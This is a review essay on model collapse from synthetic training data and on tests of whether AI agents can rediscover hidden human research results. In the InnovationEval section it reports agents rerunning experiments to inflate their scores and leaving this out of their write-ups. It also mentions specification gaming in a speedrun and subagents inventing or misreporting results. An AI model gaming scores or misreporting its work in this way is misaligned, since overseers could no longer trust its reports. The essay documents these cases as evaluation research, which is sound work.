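Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing training data with model output and adding model output to the existing data. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of very simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old, error on held-out stories rose with every generation, and the models ended up writing sentences like "It was other." When the new stories were added to the old ones, error stayed level or fell. Replacement still raised error, though more slowly,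 when the synthetic collection grew to match the size of the accumulated one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment also shows that a small model can learn coherent English from entirely machine-written text.

Accumulating data worked less well for images. With 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, error still rose, though much more slowly than when each generation's data replaced the last. The generated faces kept major differences such as gender but lost minor ones such as glasses. For a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, accumulation held error roughly constant over eight generations.

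*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of what goes missing. Le trained a very simple model that predicts each word from the two before it on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each later generation trained on a collection of the same size, with varying shares of new sentences from the book. Le then counted how many rare words (those outside the book's 1,000 most common) remained in the training text after 12 generations.

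| Training text for each generation | Rare words remaining, relative to the start | Perplexity on human text, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model's output only | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% sentences from the book | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% sentences from the book | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% sentences from the book | 86% | 1.3 times |
| Everything from all earlier generations | 100% | 1.3 times |

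By the twelfth generation, the model that trained only on its predecessor's output was writing strings like "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." Le could predict the loss of rare words without running any model, using population genetics equations for how rare gene variants vanish by chance from a small population and how migrants bring them back. Le put word frequencies into those equations and treated the sentences from the book as migrants. The predictions matched the share of rare words to within 0.03 throughout.

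The drift equations were less accurate for a pretrained model. Le repeated the experiment with OPT-125m, starting every generation from Meta's original version. The equations predicted that a third of the rare words would survive ten generations of purely synthetic text, but 59% did. Le attributes the difference to the pretrained parameters, which supply words that the training text has lost. Even so, perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102. That's a larger rise than Shumailov and colleagues found, possibly because they prompted their model with real passages, whereas Le's models generated text without prompts.

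### Why researchers disagree about whether models collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more alarming conclusion than Gerstgrasser and colleagues. It shows, for regression models and in experiments with language and image models, that when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving performance, and that larger models can make this worse.

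The example of the mean shows how so little data can matter. Suppose 1% of a pool comes from a model that never improves and whose estimate is off by 0.1. The pool's average will be off by 0.001, however large the pool becomes. With a few thousand data points, nobody would notice this error, because ordinary sampling error is much bigger. Past about a million, the synthetic 1% limits the accuracy of the average, and collecting more data in the same proportions hardly helps.

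The same model can fit both Dohmatob and colleagues' finding that the error stops falling and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that it stops rising. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions of model collapse. Under some definitions, any increase in error due to synthetic data counts as collapse. Others require the error to grow without limit, or refer to a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases, the appearance of made-up ones, or a change in how much extra data helps. Two groups disagreed about the same graph of an image model whose error doubled in five generations and then levelled off. One group called it collapse, and the other called it evidence that collapse had been avoided.

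Even the Nature paper mixes definitions, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. In its proof about bell curves, the spread of the data shrinks to zero, but the error grows because the average drifts, as in the example above. In its language experiment, perplexity rose, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider the worst outcomes unlikely because they depend on deleting all earlier data, which nobody does after training a model. They also point out that the leading laboratories already hold large collections of text from before AI writing was common. Taking the simplest mathematical model at face value, they calculate that the time until total collapse grows with dataset size, and that trillions of generations could pass before anyone noticed the onset.

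That figure covers only the point at which every output is the same. Rare material disappears much earlier, some of it in the first copy. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect to lose some rare cases and say it's unclear how many or how fast. This may be the most important loss for research, since models have often been useful for finding a neglected paper or an old proof in an obscure journal.

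### How much human data is enough

Several papers from 2026 examine how much new human data a chain of models needs. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study a pool of data that grows by equal batches. Each batch is part real and part synthetic, and nobody can tell which is which. They estimate the average and spread of the data, much as in the example above. They prove that if every batch contains some fixed share of real data, however small, the error eventually shrinks to zero.

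The error can fall very slowly when most of each batch is synthetic. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, doubling the amount of data halves the mean squared error, as it does with real data alone. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10^15 times as much at 99%.

The share of real data can shrink over time, but only slowly. If the real share of batch t falls in proportion to 1/√t, the error levels off above zero. The total number of real data points still grows without limit, but the synthetic data grow faster. So if real and synthetic data are pooled without distinction, people's contributions have to keep pace with what the machines produce.

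Turgeman and Tirer prove that when no new real data arrive, the case closest to a halt in human research, the squared error never exceeds twice that of the first estimate. When the data are a mix of real and synthetic, being able to tell them apart would help a great deal. If a pool of a million points is 90% to 95% synthetic, an estimate from the whole pool is only about as accurate as one from a thousandth of its real points.

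Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With any mixture of real and generated images, quality stayed better than at the start. With only generated images added, quality never improved, but it didn't keep getting worse. When the synthetic share was large, improvement eventually stopped, whereas the theory predicts that it only slows. They suggest that their simple model and training method may be the cause.

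Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, derive a stricter requirement for models that choose among a fixed list of outcomes, as a language model chooses its next token. They argue that earlier estimates used a measure of distance that makes very different distributions look alike when the list is long. With a better measure, the ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability rises faster than the square of the number of outcomes. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that scaling would call for hundreds of billions of human tokens for each synthetic one, far more than developers use. But the theorem only shows that this ratio is sufficient, and models may well remain stable with far less human data.

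In practice, models also learn from each other. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from one model to another whenever the second trains on the first one's output. Some points in the network are stable sources, such as nature or a model that never changes. Collapse depends on whether a model receives data, directly or through others, from models with no path back to a stable source. In one example, a model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does a second model that learns from it, even though the second also learns from a stable source.

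An archive of everything people wrote before a certain date never changes, so it would count as a stable source. The theory therefore suggests that the existing record could keep a network of models from drifting, though not necessarily that the models would improve, provided that every model draws on the record and none draws on a loop of models cut off from it.

All this assumes that facts don't change. Le tested what happens when they do, using 2,000 fictional people who each live in one of 50 cities. Each generation of OPT-125m trained on text about where they live, 30% of it up to date and the rest generated by the previous model. When nobody moved, the models named the right city for 19% of people, compared with 55% for models trained only on up-to-date text. When 40% of people moved between generations, accuracy fell to 12%, and the models named a previous city for another 8%. Models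 that started from their predecessor's parameters instead of Meta's version reached 65% when nobody moved. When 40% moved, they fell to 28% and named a previous city for another 21%. A corrected scientific result would be like a person who has moved, because old papers still give the earlier value.

Le also asks who will supply the up-to-date text, using a mathematical model of people who can either find something out themselves or ask an AI, which takes no effort. If the effort of finding out cancels 30% of the value of a right answer, people keep switching to the AI until it is right only 70% of the time, which leaves them no better off than before the AI existed. If they can easily check the AI's answers, and find out for themselves when it is wrong, they end up much better off. Le has not tested this with real people, and it assumes that finding out takes everyone the same effort. When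 the effort differs, those who find learning hardest do gain.

### How developers train on synthetic data without collapse

One reason for developers to use synthetic data is that human text is limited. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues (2024), of the research group Epoch AI, that about one quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens of text are available for pretraining. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Two more 7.5-fold increases, like the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3, would come close to using up the quadrillion.

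Marchi and colleagues write that high-quality human text has already run out, though they state this as background and don't measure it. Both claims could be true if developers don't want most of the quadrillion tokens. Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 doesn't settle the matter because it is only a minimum. Even with no more text to add, developers can train on the same text again, as they did for the largest OLMo 2 model.

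Developers use synthetic data differently from the way the experiments did. They keep the human text, so their practice is closer to the experiments that added model output to human text than to those that replaced it. They also don't usually ask a model to write freely and then train on everything it produces.

One alternative is to have a model rewrite real documents, for example as clearer explanations or as questions and answers. The facts come from the document, so a rare fact can survive even if the model would never have produced it unprompted. In the earlier example, each synthetic number would start from an actual measurement instead of the estimate. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's software for producing synthetic data on a large scale, cites work on rephrasing web pages and on invented characters who, as a group, match real-world statistics. The rewriting model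 can still introduce errors or drop details, but errors don't build up if each round returns to the original documents.

The effect of filtering a model's output before training on it depends on the filter. In Le's experiments, keeping the text that looked most like good human writing made things worse. When a second model, trained on human text, selected the most plausible output of the Darwin model, only 2% of the rare words remained after 12 generations, compared with 20% without a filter. With OPT-125m, keeping the half of the output that the model rated most likely left 5% of the rare words, while keeping a random half left 57%. Rare words make a sentence look less plausible, so these filters remove them. A filter that favoured rare words kept more of them, along with the mistakes around them. The setting that controls how varied a model's writing is has a similar effect. *Reviewing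 Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) points out that a low setting removes unlikely words, and in the TinyStories experiment low settings made error rise faster.

A verifier checks whether a model's output is correct, however unusual it looks. A laboratory measurement adds information about the world, and a proof checker adds computation that the model can't do reliably. Developers can therefore train on checked answers with much less risk of repeating the model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes heavy use of such checks.

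Verifiers have limits too. Le cites Yi and colleagues (2026), who found that a verifier can raise a model only to the verifier's own level, and other studies in which repeated self-improvement kept answers correct but made them less varied. Marchi and colleagues add that verification takes a lot of computing. Much of what a model learns in pretraining, such as history or the customs of a field, cannot be checked quickly.

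The evidence on the largest current models is indirect. Models have kept improving as AI-written text has spread across the web and developers have added synthetic data, so such data probably doesn't always damage models. But new human text, larger datasets and more computing power arrived at the same time and could also explain the improvement. Public experiments on model collapse use models thousands of times smaller, and no developer appears to have published results from training several generations of a frontier model on a fixed set of human text with only synthetic text added.

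### Collapse in scientific and medical data

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes experiments over four generations with models that write clinical text and models that produce chest X-rays. One test asked whether more synthetic data would make up for the lack of real data. Each generation in the comparison group trained on 5,000 synthetic texts, while the number in the other group rose from 10,000 in the first generation to 25,000 in the fourth. The X-ray experiment used the same proportions, starting from a base of 500 images. The extra data gave minimal protection.

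This result is worse than the example of the mean would suggest. In that example, four generations at a fixed dataset size add four units of variance, while datasets two, three, four and five times as large add 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 1.3 units. If sampling error had been the main problem, the larger datasets should have removed about two thirds of the damage. They didn't, which suggests that the models were making the other kinds of error. Those come from the models and their training, and a larger sample only reproduces them more accurately.

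Adding a moderate amount of synthetic data to real data can be harmless. *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples* (2026) reports that in tests on medical datasets, adding 22.7% synthetic data generally left performance close to that of real data alone, while adding 90.9% typically lowered it.

Le also tested scientific writing, using 20,700 abstracts of language-processing papers from 2023 to 2026. Each generation of OPT-125m trained on 30% real abstracts and 70% output from the previous generation. When predicting words in real abstracts, these models gave the correct word about 19% less probability than models trained only on real abstracts if the word was common, and about 38% less if it was rare. When each generation started from the previous one's parameters, the drop for rare words was 56% and still growing. Rare words in these abstracts include specialised terms and the names of new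 methods, so a model's output could still sound scientific while its details became less accurate.

Switching to newer abstracts at each generation made little difference. The newer papers mostly added vocabulary and didn't contradict the older ones, whereas new data about the fictional people contradicted the old when someone changed cities.

### Imitation and discovery

All these experiments measure how well a model matches data that people or nature produced, not whether it can discover something. A model could match human text almost perfectly and never produce a new idea. A somewhat degraded model might still find a proof if it could make a million attempts and a proof checker rejected the bad ones.

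The fresh human data in many of the experiments also isn't new knowledge. Le's Darwin models received more sentences from the same book, which would still be available if all research stopped. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about the value of returning to existing human work than about the value of adding to it.

The models also had no way to look things up. A research agent that has lost a rare fact from its parameters can still find it in a paper if something prompts it to search. Forgetting would do more harm when a discovery depends on noticing a connection that nobody has thought to look for.

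Some measures of collapse would count a discovery as a fault. Shumailov and colleagues treat it as a sign of damage when later generations of a model write things the original never would have. In a loop without checks, such output is nearly always wrong. But the original model would also be unlikely to write a correct proof by a new method. If AlphaProof's proofs are as unlike a mathematician's as Silver and Sutton say, they would count as drift in a test of how closely it imitates human proofs.

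## Tests in which AI must find a human result it has not seen

In a hidden-result test, experimenters keep a recent human discovery from a model and see how far the model gets toward finding it from earlier research. This is close to what would happen if human research stopped, because in both cases the model has only the research people did up to some date. Because people have already made the discovery, the experimenters also know that it is possible.

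The simplest way to hide a result is to choose one published after the model's training data ends and to cut the model off from the internet. If the researchers haven't published yet, the model can browse freely. Both methods work with the strongest models but hide only a few months of science. Training a new model only on old text hides decades, but so far such models have been much weaker.

A failed test can have more than one cause. Suppose a hidden method improves some score, and call that improvement 1. Let h be the share of it that a model achieves with the method hidden, and p the share it achieves with the paper in front of it. The model's shortfall then splits into two parts:

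1 − h = (p − h) + (1 − p)

Suppose a model scores h when the result is hidden and p when it is supplied, where 1 is a perfect score. Then p − h is how much the model lost by not having the idea, and 1 − p is how far it fell short even with the idea. If h is 0.15 and p is 0.95, the model needed somebody's idea. If h is 0.15 and p is 0.3, the idea would have helped only a little, and the model's main trouble is getting methods to work. Only p − h is evidence that AI needs new human ideas, so a hidden-result test is much more informative when the experimenters also run it with the result supplied.

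### A training method that two models had to find for themselves

Epoch AI's InnovationEval includes that second run. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the evaluation's first round, in which agents had to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining. The hidden result was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from a January 2026 paper.

Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a model little more than a score for each attempt, even when more feedback is available. When a program fails, for example, the computer usually also returns an error message. SDPO adds that message to the model's input, and the same model then assigns different probabilities to the words of its failed attempt. It may now give the faulty line a low probability. SDPO trains the model to give those revised probabilities without the message.

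Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method as a baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours each, enough to run eight graphics processors for about two weeks. The agents had no internet access and had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. Epoch judged them by their gain in performance, so an agent could have succeeded with a method quite unlike SDPO.

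Neither came close to SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, apparently by copying earlier methods available to it. The method also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the rules, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both agents overstated what they had achieved. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a method has no effect and scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the baseline, and the best of fifty about 2.2. The transcripts show that both models had recognised this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints"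 but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. Both also described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such research carefully, which makes it less valuable.

While Epoch was finishing the study, developers released models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of all with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, but its transcript shows that it searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. No model matched the original result in any of these cases, so p is below 1. Sol missed 85%, and it would probably have missed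 part of that even if somebody had told it the answer.

The comparison is also harsh because Epoch chose SDPO knowing that it worked. Many other people were presumably trying to improve reinforcement learning, and most of their attempts were less successful. A human team with the same computing budget, starting just before SDPO, could easily have failed too. A fairer test of AI against the whole human field would use many hidden methods and give the agents many attempts at each. This test used only one method, so it shows that two leading models couldn't find SDPO on their own in autumn 2026, but not how often such models would fail.

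### Research questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers were unpublished, a method they call shadow evaluation. The researchers who wrote two unpublished papers stated each paper's central research question without hinting at promising approaches. An agent then had six days to write a paper answering the question, and the researchers who had posed it graded the agent's paper as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

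One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model use each, rented GPUs and full web access. They could also consult their own AI reviewer and three outside reviewing tools.

The human authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand," but gave the paper 3 out of 4 for originality. Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. With almost no help, the agents also read the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. They also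 made minor findings that interested the authors.

The agents' main mistake was to drop good ideas after weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered within fourteen hours, using small experiments on artificial data. With about 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of that kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called that step "a huge leap."

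The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders found most serious, but mixed them with many minor complaints. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Neither agent spent even half of its model budget. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers through reinforcement learning. But they can't tell whether this one is reliable, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record.

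So the agents had starting ideas and could run experiments, but they lacked the judgement to choose a test strong enough to settle a question and to recognise when a whole approach had failed. Supplying the human answer would have removed the need for much of that judgement, so in the earlier formula much of this failure would count towards p − h, even though the agents' first ideas were reasonable. Poor judgement can also lower p, because an experiment can run without errors and still be the wrong one. That may be why Kirgis and colleagues could find the engineering sound while Epoch found that models struggled to carry out a method they had been given.

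The two studies also had different results on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Their agents started with attractive claims but gave them up when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught five cases in which its subagents had invented or misreported results. The studies may differ because they used different models, or because Epoch's task gave the agents a score they could inflate, while the question about personas had no such score.

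The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a particular way. The sample of two papers was also small. The agents had six days for questions that had taken people months, though Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents left much of what they had unused. The agents also had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results.

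Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they say this could have affected how they designed the test and read the results. Before sharing any results, the team surveyed twelve of its coauthors. The median estimate of the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Nearly everyone who answered expected the agents to get stuck on unresolvable engineering errors, but the agents did not. The team later repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This time the agent used real data, but it managed its budget just as badly in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in a little over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It also produced nothing novel.

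### Speedruns with and without the human record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model with 124 million parameters as efficiently as possible. On one track, contestants try to reach a fixed level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. They can change only the optimizer (the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the parameters), its settings, and the parameters' starting values. The contest keeps a history of human records, which makes it simple to measure how much of people's progress an AI can reproduce.

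Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could read submissions that people had posted publicly. The company let agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work on the contest for two weeks in spring 2026, and they used about 10,000 training runs. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human mark of 2,990.

The agent's winning recipe depended heavily on Contra-Muon, a method that a contestant had posted during the contest. The agent found it only because it had stopped working and fetched the latest submissions when staff restarted it. In another round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The company concluded that agents "need upstream human records to keep improving."

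That is the most direct support these tests give to the argument that AI needs new human results. But the novelty check was strict. It excluded combinations of known methods, which the agents were good at and which scientists often use to make progress.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a second experiment, published in August 2026, in which the agents had no internet access. The company ran 153 attempts with 18 models, giving each attempt eight GPUs, and some attempts lasted more than a week. The agents started from a recipe that takes 3,290 steps. They knew a better one existed but not what it was. The best human claim at the time was 2,600 steps, so a model that reached 2,945 would have closed half the gap.

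| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result (steps) | Share of gap closed | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

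Fable 5's run came closer to a pass than any other in these tests. Prime Intellect accepted a result only if eight training runs on fixed random seeds beat the target on average by a set margin. A recipe would do this by luck about one time in a thousand. Two runs by the same model were still about 54 steps apart after a day, or 8% of the gap, and Prime Intellect continued only the best of at least three runs. The order of models with similar results therefore means little, but Fable 5 was 194 steps ahead of Opus 5.

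GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. It got down to 2,950 steps with access to people's submissions and 3,234 without them. Some of that difference must come from time, because the spring project lasted two weeks and let each agent build on earlier rounds, while the offline run lasted about a day. The difference is still consistent with GPT-5.5 having relied on people's submissions. Fable 5 got much further without them, so the dependence may be weaker in stronger models.

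None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, resembling ones already in the literature, so the experiment mainly hid how to combine and tune them. The best models did better because they experimented better. Weaker ones abandoned an idea after one bad run, or blamed the idea for a crash in their own code. Stronger ones repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer gain from changing one setting at a time, it tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

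Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty and couldn't tell whether it came from the contest or from a real limit of the models. In a few trials it had let agents search for papers, and it found that agents were slightly more creative without this access. A handful of runs isn't much evidence, but if the finding holds up, a constant supply of other people's results may sometimes hinder new ideas, as Silver and Sutton would expect.

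The human record may also have been set with help from AI. An AI agent held the best mark in May, and later contestants could build on its recipe or use their own agents. Recent machine learning results that people clearly reached without AI are getting harder to find.

Fable 5's result is also hard to reconcile with its complete failure on InnovationEval. Kirgis and colleagues say that Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That might explain the failure, but not why it did so well in the speedrun. The tasks also differ. The speedrun returns a clear score after each short training run, and many small improvements add up. InnovationEval called for a single idea as good as SDPO, and its experiments were more expensive.

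The company Intology tested AI agents on the same contest in its NanoGPT-Bench. According to Prime Intellect, the agents had about 2.7 days, eight GPUs and no internet, and they recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. Fable 5 achieved much more, but it had more time, and the two percentages measure different gaps. Both percentages depend on which human results the experimenters count as the starting point.

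METR (2026) compared agents with people on cost. It defined an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people start to achieve more than AI for the same money. In the speedrun, it estimated that people need very roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each further 1% improvement. After spending more than $10,000 on agents in preliminary runs from July, METR put their horizon at $0 to $3,000. So the agents were competitive for at most about the first 1% of improvement, and beyond that it was cheaper to hire a person. If human research stopped, however, there would be nobody to hire, so whether agents keep finding improvements at all would matter more than what each one costs.

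### Models trained only on old text

A recent result usually lies close to what a model has already read. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would require a much larger step. Developers would train an AI only on text written up to about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The gap would be only four years of physics, compared with two thousand years of mathematics for Della Corte's Babylonian AI.

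Existing vintage models are too small for a fair attempt. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of old text. The smaller OLMo 2 models trained on about 15 times as much text. Developers can scan more old books and newspapers, but only a limited amount of text from that period exists. They could also have the model write additional text, but training a model on its own output can make it worse.

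Talkie's developers also built a modern twin, a model of the same design trained on present-day text, which makes Talkie's failures easier to interpret. If both models fail at a physics problem, the likely cause is their size or training, and Talkie's lack of later text may be irrelevant. If only Talkie fails, the cause is more likely to be something in the later text. But that text contains many more worked examples and clearer explanations as well as later ideas, and a simple comparison can't separate their effects.

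Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is smaller still, with 3.3 billion parameters. Hla gave it descriptions of the observations that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. Some of its answers described light as made up of definite quantities of energy, and others came near the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, both central ideas of twentieth-century physics. But a model that produces many answers will produce some good sentences, and someone who already knows the physics has to pick them out. Einstein also had to work out what the equivalence of gravity and acceleration implied and find an equation that gave the right orbit for Mercury.

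The observations given to the AI are a hint. Physicists in 1900 had many puzzling measurements and did not know which few would matter. An experimenter who knows the answer selects the right ones and presents them together. This makes the AI's task much easier than the physicists' and leaves out the step at which Kirgis and colleagues' agents went wrong, which was deciding what evidence to look for.

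Later text can also leak into the training data. Archives misdate documents, and a scan of an 1880 book may include an introduction from 1965. If 0.01% of Talkie's 260 billion tokens came from after the cutoff, that would be 26 million tokens, about as many as in a few hundred books. One encyclopedia article on relativity among them could spoil Hassabis's test. Further training can also leak later knowledge if developers use a modern model, which has already been trained on relativity, to write practice conversations or grade answers.

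We can't yet learn much from vintage models about whether AI could make a large conceptual leap on its own, because a success might be due to leakage and a failure might be due to the model's small size. A convincing success would need a model close in ability to current ones, a training set carefully searched for leaks, and a result developed far enough to be checked, such as a correct prediction that nobody had put into the prompt. Researchers could then check the result against old observations. For example, the 1919 measurements of starlight bending around the sun would test the model's theory as well as they tested Einstein's.

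### How quickly the results go out of date

Scores on these tests are changing quickly. In Prime Intellect's offline speedrun, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5, one of the two agents the company had chosen three months earlier, closed 8%. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar change in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly adjusted an existing recipe, and all their runs ended up shortening the training schedule. Fable made its own changes to a better recipe. This wasn't a hidden-result test, since the agents could start from earlier solutions. Models can also find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted, which the post's title calls "specification gaming".

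In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) based the conclusion in their title on METR's own evaluations of public models, and added that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. METR had been timing people on a large set of tasks to find the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI could complete. In its earlier results, that length doubled about every four months. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

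Progress was less impressive where a computer can't check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI and that its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues' agents had trouble deciding which experiments were worth running. These results fit the explanation that reinforcement learning works best when a verifier can score each attempt. Rapid progress on tasks a computer can check therefore doesn't guarantee similar progress on tasks it can't.

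Opinions differ on how much this gap matters. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team behind the shadow evaluations argue that agents can speed up narrow work, such as making models more efficient, but that the slowest part of research will limit overall progress. If AI does half the work a hundred times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project finishes only about twice as fast. They grant that nobody knows whether open-ended research is really the slow part, or how soon better training could fix the agents' weaknesses. Without people, the work that agents can't do would not get done.

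Others might reply that AI will get better mostly through measurable improvements, where agents are already strong. The hidden-result tests can't settle this, because they cover only machine learning, where a computer can run the experiments. They are weak evidence about fields where progress depends on a new measurement. They also don't let AI build up a research tradition. An agent gets days or weeks, starts from a human baseline and usually works alone, while AI systems left to themselves could publish, criticise and extend each other's results for years. Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence, since AI has solved problems there that no human had solved.

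The hidden results also keep ending up in new models' training data. SDPO appeared in January 2026, and by autumn the newest models had apparently memorised it, so Epoch needs another recent method for its next round. Kirgis and colleagues need authors who will share papers before publication. Both tests depend on people discovering things that AI hasn't yet found, so if human research stopped, experimenters would soon run out of results to hide and could no longer compare new models with people in this way.

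## Systems that produce their own evidence

A system can learn without human examples if it can try something and reliably find out whether it worked. Board games provided the first clear demonstration, and the approach now works in parts of mathematics and computing. Silver and Sutton expect it to work in science too. But the further these systems have moved from games, the more human work they have needed to get started.

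### Games learned from the rules alone

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles in the board game Go. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. In 2017 *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random parameters and no human games.

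AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Given a board position, a neural network assigned each possible move a probability and estimated who would win. A search program then used the network to run 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, which usually led to a better move than the network's initial choice. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner. The training algorithm then adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network made the search stronger, so the next games provided better training data.

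After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The two programs had different designs, so this match doesn't show how much the human games mattered. To test that, AlphaGo Zero's developers trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used a similar method but also used human games and hand-designed inputs.

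AlphaGo Zero also went beyond what people knew about Go. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variants. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", long chases that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program that people had refined by hand, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi it won 90 of 100 games against the leading program, Elmo. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialised processors to generate practice games during that time.

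People supplied AlphaZero's rules, network design, search method and computers. They also had to train a new network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well, so what AlphaZero learned was specific to each game even though the method was general.

Games suit this method for two reasons. Every game ends with a result, however badly both sides play, so even a program that moves at random gets useful feedback from its first game. The rules also describe the game completely, so a practice game is the same as a real one. Mathematics has the second advantage but not the first, because a random series of proof steps almost never proves anything interesting. Systems that prove theorems have therefore usually started from human text.

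### Language models that set their own problems

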